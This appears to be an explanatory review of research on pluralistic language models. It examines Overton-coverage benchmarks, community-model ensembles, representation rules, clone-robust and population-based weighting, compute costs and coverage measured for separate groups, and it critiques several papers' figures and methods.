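*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines viewpoints by how people vote. About 1,200 Americans voted for or against statements about 60 questions, and an algorithm grouped people with similar votes into viewpoints. Participants also rated how well answers from eight general language models represented their own view. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

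On average, a single model covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints. All eight models together covered 69%, counting a viewpoint if any of their separate answers covered it. If each model had covered a random 39% of viewpoints, independently of the others, the eight would have covered about 98%. So the models mostly covered the same viewpoints, and together they covered about as many as two or three independent models would have. Community models could overlap at least as much when, as in *Modular Pluralism*, they all start as copies of one model.

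Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. The weighted and unweighted versions can differ greatly.

| Question and model | Viewpoints found | Viewpoints covered | Participants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, o4-mini | 6 | 33% | 66% |
| Gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 15% | 82% |
| Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 50% | 7% |

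The percentages imply that about 60 people answered each question, so about one person held each of the four viewpoints that Claude covered on Russia. Dividing opinions too finely therefore causes much the same problem as dividing people too finely. The unweighted figure suits an Overton answer if every viewpoint is a real position, but a builder should check how many people hold each one before training a model to supply it.

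### Political, continental and mixed pools

*Modular Pluralism* includes an early direct comparison of different pools. It measures coverage against Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists relevant values for each situation. For example, free speech is a value listed for the situation of taking down 4chan. For each value, a small language model judges whether any sentence in the answer expresses it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that this method checks for predefined values and doesn't establish which viewpoints people hold.

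The percentages also depend on the judge, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same one. With its default political pool and ChatGPT as the main model, the ensemble covered 29% of the values according to one judge and 55% according to another.

The gain in coverage also depends on the main model. The same six community models raised coverage from 19% to 36% when the main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and from 17% to 29% with 13 billion. With 7 billion, coverage fell from 17% to 15%. A small main model may be unable to combine six comments into one answer, in which case adding more communities won't help.

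To compare pools, the researchers trained one model per continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. They tested the political models alone, the continent models alone, and a mixture of both. These are the results with ChatGPT, which was then GPT-3.5.

| Test | Better if | Political | Continents | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered in an Overton answer | Higher | 29.0% | 25.8% | 37.8% |
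| Accuracy in judging whether a value supports or opposes an action | Higher | 73% | 60% | 78% |
| Steering towards groups in US surveys | Lower | 0.346 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Distance from the target on moral choices | Lower | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Distance from national survey answers | Lower | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

The mixed pool did best on everything except the US surveys, where both pools with continent models did clearly worse than the political one. Comments about customs in Asia or Africa may distract the main model from how Americans disagree. But the paper doesn't define the US survey score. It marks lower values as better and describes the result as a loss, while elsewhere it measures the same task by accuracy, where higher is better.

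The last two rows use Jensen-Shannon distance. For moral choices, the target comes from the researchers' judgment, not survey data. All the probability goes to one action when they consider the right choice clear, and it is split evenly when they consider the choice ambiguous.

A second set of results, labelled Llama 2 13B, appears to contain a mistake, because its figures for the political pool are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the 7B model. If all three pools used the 7B model, mixing raised coverage from 15% to 25%. If only the political figures are wrong, the correct coverage figure is 29%, and mixing reduced coverage to 25%. The evidence that a mixed pool covers more values therefore comes mainly from the ChatGPT results.

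The mixed pool also contains more models than either of its parts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of size. A fairer test would replace some political models with continent models and keep the total at six. Testing a larger pool of only political models would also help.

Another experiment added one model at a time to the political pool. Adding an Asian model reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average. Adding an African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, which would take a distance of 0.30 to 0.28. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same, which suggests that the gains came from the new models' relevance and not just from a larger pool. The gains are small, perhaps because each new model had only one seventh of the weight, even on questions about its own region.

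### How much of the pool reaches the answer

The main model can leave out a new community's comment even when the comment is valuable. In *Modular Pluralism*, an average of 51% of the comments supported even one sentence of the final answer. Comments from the Reddit models did so more often (58%) than those from the news models (45%). About a third of the sentences in the answers did not come from any of the comments.

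If each comment independently has a 51% chance of reaching the answer, an argument that appears in two comments has about a 76% chance, compared with 51% for an argument that only one community makes. The process therefore favours arguments that several communities share, although a builder usually adds a narrow community for the arguments that no other community makes.

Large pools make this worse because the answer has limited space. *Modular Pluralism* caps answers at 512 tokens. Split evenly, that gives six communities about 85 tokens each, enough for a short argument, but it gives fifty communities only about ten each, so the main model would have to omit or merge most of them. A builder could allow longer answers, but few users would read fifty arguments.

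*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule from voting theory, called justified representation, to a similar problem in the comment sections of news sites. If a site has $n$ users and highlights $k$ comments, then in any group of at least $n/k$ users who all approve of the same comment, at least one must approve of a highlighted comment. In the paper's example, there are six users and three places, so the rule applies to any two users who approve of the same comment. Choosing the comments with the most support across both political camps would leave four of the six users with no highlighted comment they approve of.

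If the pool has fifty comments and the answer has room for five, the rule would protect any fifth of the population that approves of the same comment. The groups come from people's approvals, so nobody has to decide in advance whether religion or party matters for the question. In an experiment with comments about campus protests, the rule gave more people a comment they approved of without lowering the selection's quality on other measures.

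The guarantee is weak, however. A group counts as represented even if only one member approves of a selected comment, and groups smaller than a fifth of the population are not covered. The builder also needs votes on the comments from real people, which few ensembles have.

### When one community becomes two

As the earlier example with two Republican models showed, splitting a community in two increases its influence when all models have equal weights. In a pool of three, its share rises from one third to one half, although nobody has changed their mind. In general, splitting one of $k$ communities into $m$ identical parts gives it a share of

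$$\frac{m}{k - 1 + m}$$

With three communities, splitting one into five parts would give that community 71% of the weight. This can happen by accident when a builder has more data on one community and divides it more finely than the others. The extra weight also gives political parties and other organised groups a reason to ask for separate models for their factions.

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and have long looked for voting rules that clones can't distort. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm estimates how good each answer is. They prove that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can substantially change the standard algorithm's estimates. They instead weight each answer by how distinct it is, measured as the share of all possible answers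 that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

They illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1, where each point is a possible answer. Three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get distinctness weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the answer at (1, 1) then appears at (0.9, 1). With equal weights, the share of the total weight at or near (1, 1) would rise from one third to one half, as in the pool of three communities. With distinctness weights, it rises only from 0.375 to 0.42.

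Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the standard algorithm's top-ranked topic from romance to art but hardly affected the weighted algorithm. They built this example to show the problem and make no claim about how often near-duplicates occur in practice.

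The method applies only partly to communities, because its clones are answers, not the people who judge them. A second copy of an answer adds almost no information, but a second community with the same opinions may contain millions more people. Suppose two communities, each with 40% of the population, unanimously support a policy, and a third with 20% unanimously opposes it. Support across the population is 80%, but equal weights give 67%, and distinctness weights that treat the two supporting communities as clones give 50%.

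Similarity between communities also changes with the question. Mainline Protestants and members of historically Black churches would have nearly the same views on abortion but not on homosexuality, so a builder would need different weights for each question. Writing style would be an even worse measure of similarity, since Catholics and former Mormons can write alike on Reddit.

Population weights are simpler when the builder has population counts. Distinctness weights are more useful for communities that nobody has counted, such as forums, because they can at least limit the effect of duplicates.

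### Weights for different purposes

Weighting communities by population share is right for estimating public opinion, but a system may have another purpose. Suppose three communities make up 70%, 25% and 5% of a population, and 40%, 60% and 90% of their members, respectively, support a policy.

| Rule | Weights | Support in the answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 70%, 25%, 5% | 47.5% | Estimate public opinion |
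| Population share, with a minimum of 20% | 59%, 21%, 20% | 54% | Keep a small community from disappearing |
| Equal | 33% each | 63% | Give every community the same visibility |

The same opinions produce a majority against the policy under one rule and a majority for it under the other two. Wu and Bodhwani ask builders to state whether a system estimates the distribution of human opinion or deliberately changes it. A builder who weights communities equally could describe the result as "averaged across three communities", but it would be wrong to describe it as "63% of people".

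There can be good reasons to change the distribution. Disabled people are a minority in a debate about assisted dying, but the law could affect them more than most people, so a tool for public deliberation might reasonably give their arguments extra room. Political institutions also give some minorities extra weight. Malta has 6 seats in the European Parliament and Germany has 96, although Germany has roughly 150 times as many people.

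When a system must give everyone the same answer, a builder could instead choose the answer that the least satisfied community likes best. This protects minorities strongly, but it lets one small community decide the outcome, whose apparent dissatisfaction may be partly sampling error.

Accuracy scores are not enough to decide between equal weights and population shares. Equal weights scored higher in Demographic Pluralism, but the difference was tiny, and a better score would not make them an estimate of how common each view is.

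Population weights also require communities that don't overlap, and a mixed pool breaks this condition. An Indian who posts in a left-wing forum belongs to both the Asian and the left-wing community. In the earlier example of a town with 90 churchgoers and 60 forum users, counting the 50 people in both groups twice raised support for assisted dying from 50% to 60%.

One fix is to divide each person's weight among their communities. The 50 people in both groups would count as half a person in each, which gives the church a weight of 65 and the forum a weight of 35. But this produces the right total only if the builder also recalculates each community's opinion with the same half weights. Support is then 24 out of 65 in the church and 26 out of 35 in the forum, or 50 out of 100 overall. If the community models still represent all their members equally, with 49% support in the church and 77%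 in the forum, the new weights lower the estimate only from 60% to 59%. The builder therefore needs every person's memberships and answers, and with that data could average the answers directly.

### What each extra model costs

The earlier estimate that six community models add about 10% to computing time is based only on the models' parameter counts and leaves out the extra work the main model does to read their comments. If every comment has the full 512 tokens, the main model reads 3,072 extra tokens before it writes an Overton answer of at most 512. With fifty communities, it would read 25,600. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many input tokens at once, but every token still passes through all 405 billion parameters.

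A distributional answer from fifty communities takes fifty runs of the main model. A steerable answer can take much less computation. *Modular Pluralism* puts the extra computation at 1.7%, assuming that only the best-fitting community model runs. But in the method the paper describes, all the community models generate comments before the main model selects from them. To run only one community model, the system would have to choose a community by its description instead of by its model's comment.

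### Coverage for each group

An answer that covers nine of ten viewpoints gets a high coverage score for the whole population, but the missing viewpoint might be the main view of a small religious community. A builder who divides people more finely to include such communities needs to measure coverage separately for each of them.

Wu and Bodhwani looked for such tests in research available by 14 October 2026. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 met their criteria of a clear pluralistic aim and a human population to compare against. Only four of these tested Overton pluralism, all with an undivided population. None tested coverage by country or demographic subgroup. The criteria were strict, and they don't claim that nobody has studied the question.

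One of the four, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, does compare groups, but on how accurately a language model predicted participants' ratings. The model's errors differed slightly by party and not detectably by sex or ethnicity. This suggests that the automated judge is about equally accurate across these groups, not that the answers cover their views equally well. Measuring coverage by group would need many more people, since a representative sample of 60 Americans would include only about eight who are Black.

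Wu and Bodhwani propose asking good samples of several groups the same question, collecting candidate views from them, and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A builder could then calculate coverage and validity separately for Catholics and evangelicals, and see which views they share. A stereotype about Catholics would not count unless Catholic respondents supported it.

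Newer tests measure coverage better in other ways. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares models' book reviews with people's. With personas in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage was considerably lower for perspectives, which are the ways reviewers combine topics. A pool could similarly mention every argument about assisted dying and still miss people who hold an unusual combination of them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids predefined categories and compares models' writing with individual people's responses, so its results depend less on how researchers group opinions.

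*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. A person who mentions being Catholic when asking for the full range of views on assisted dying may therefore get a narrower answer, even if the system's pool contains every view.
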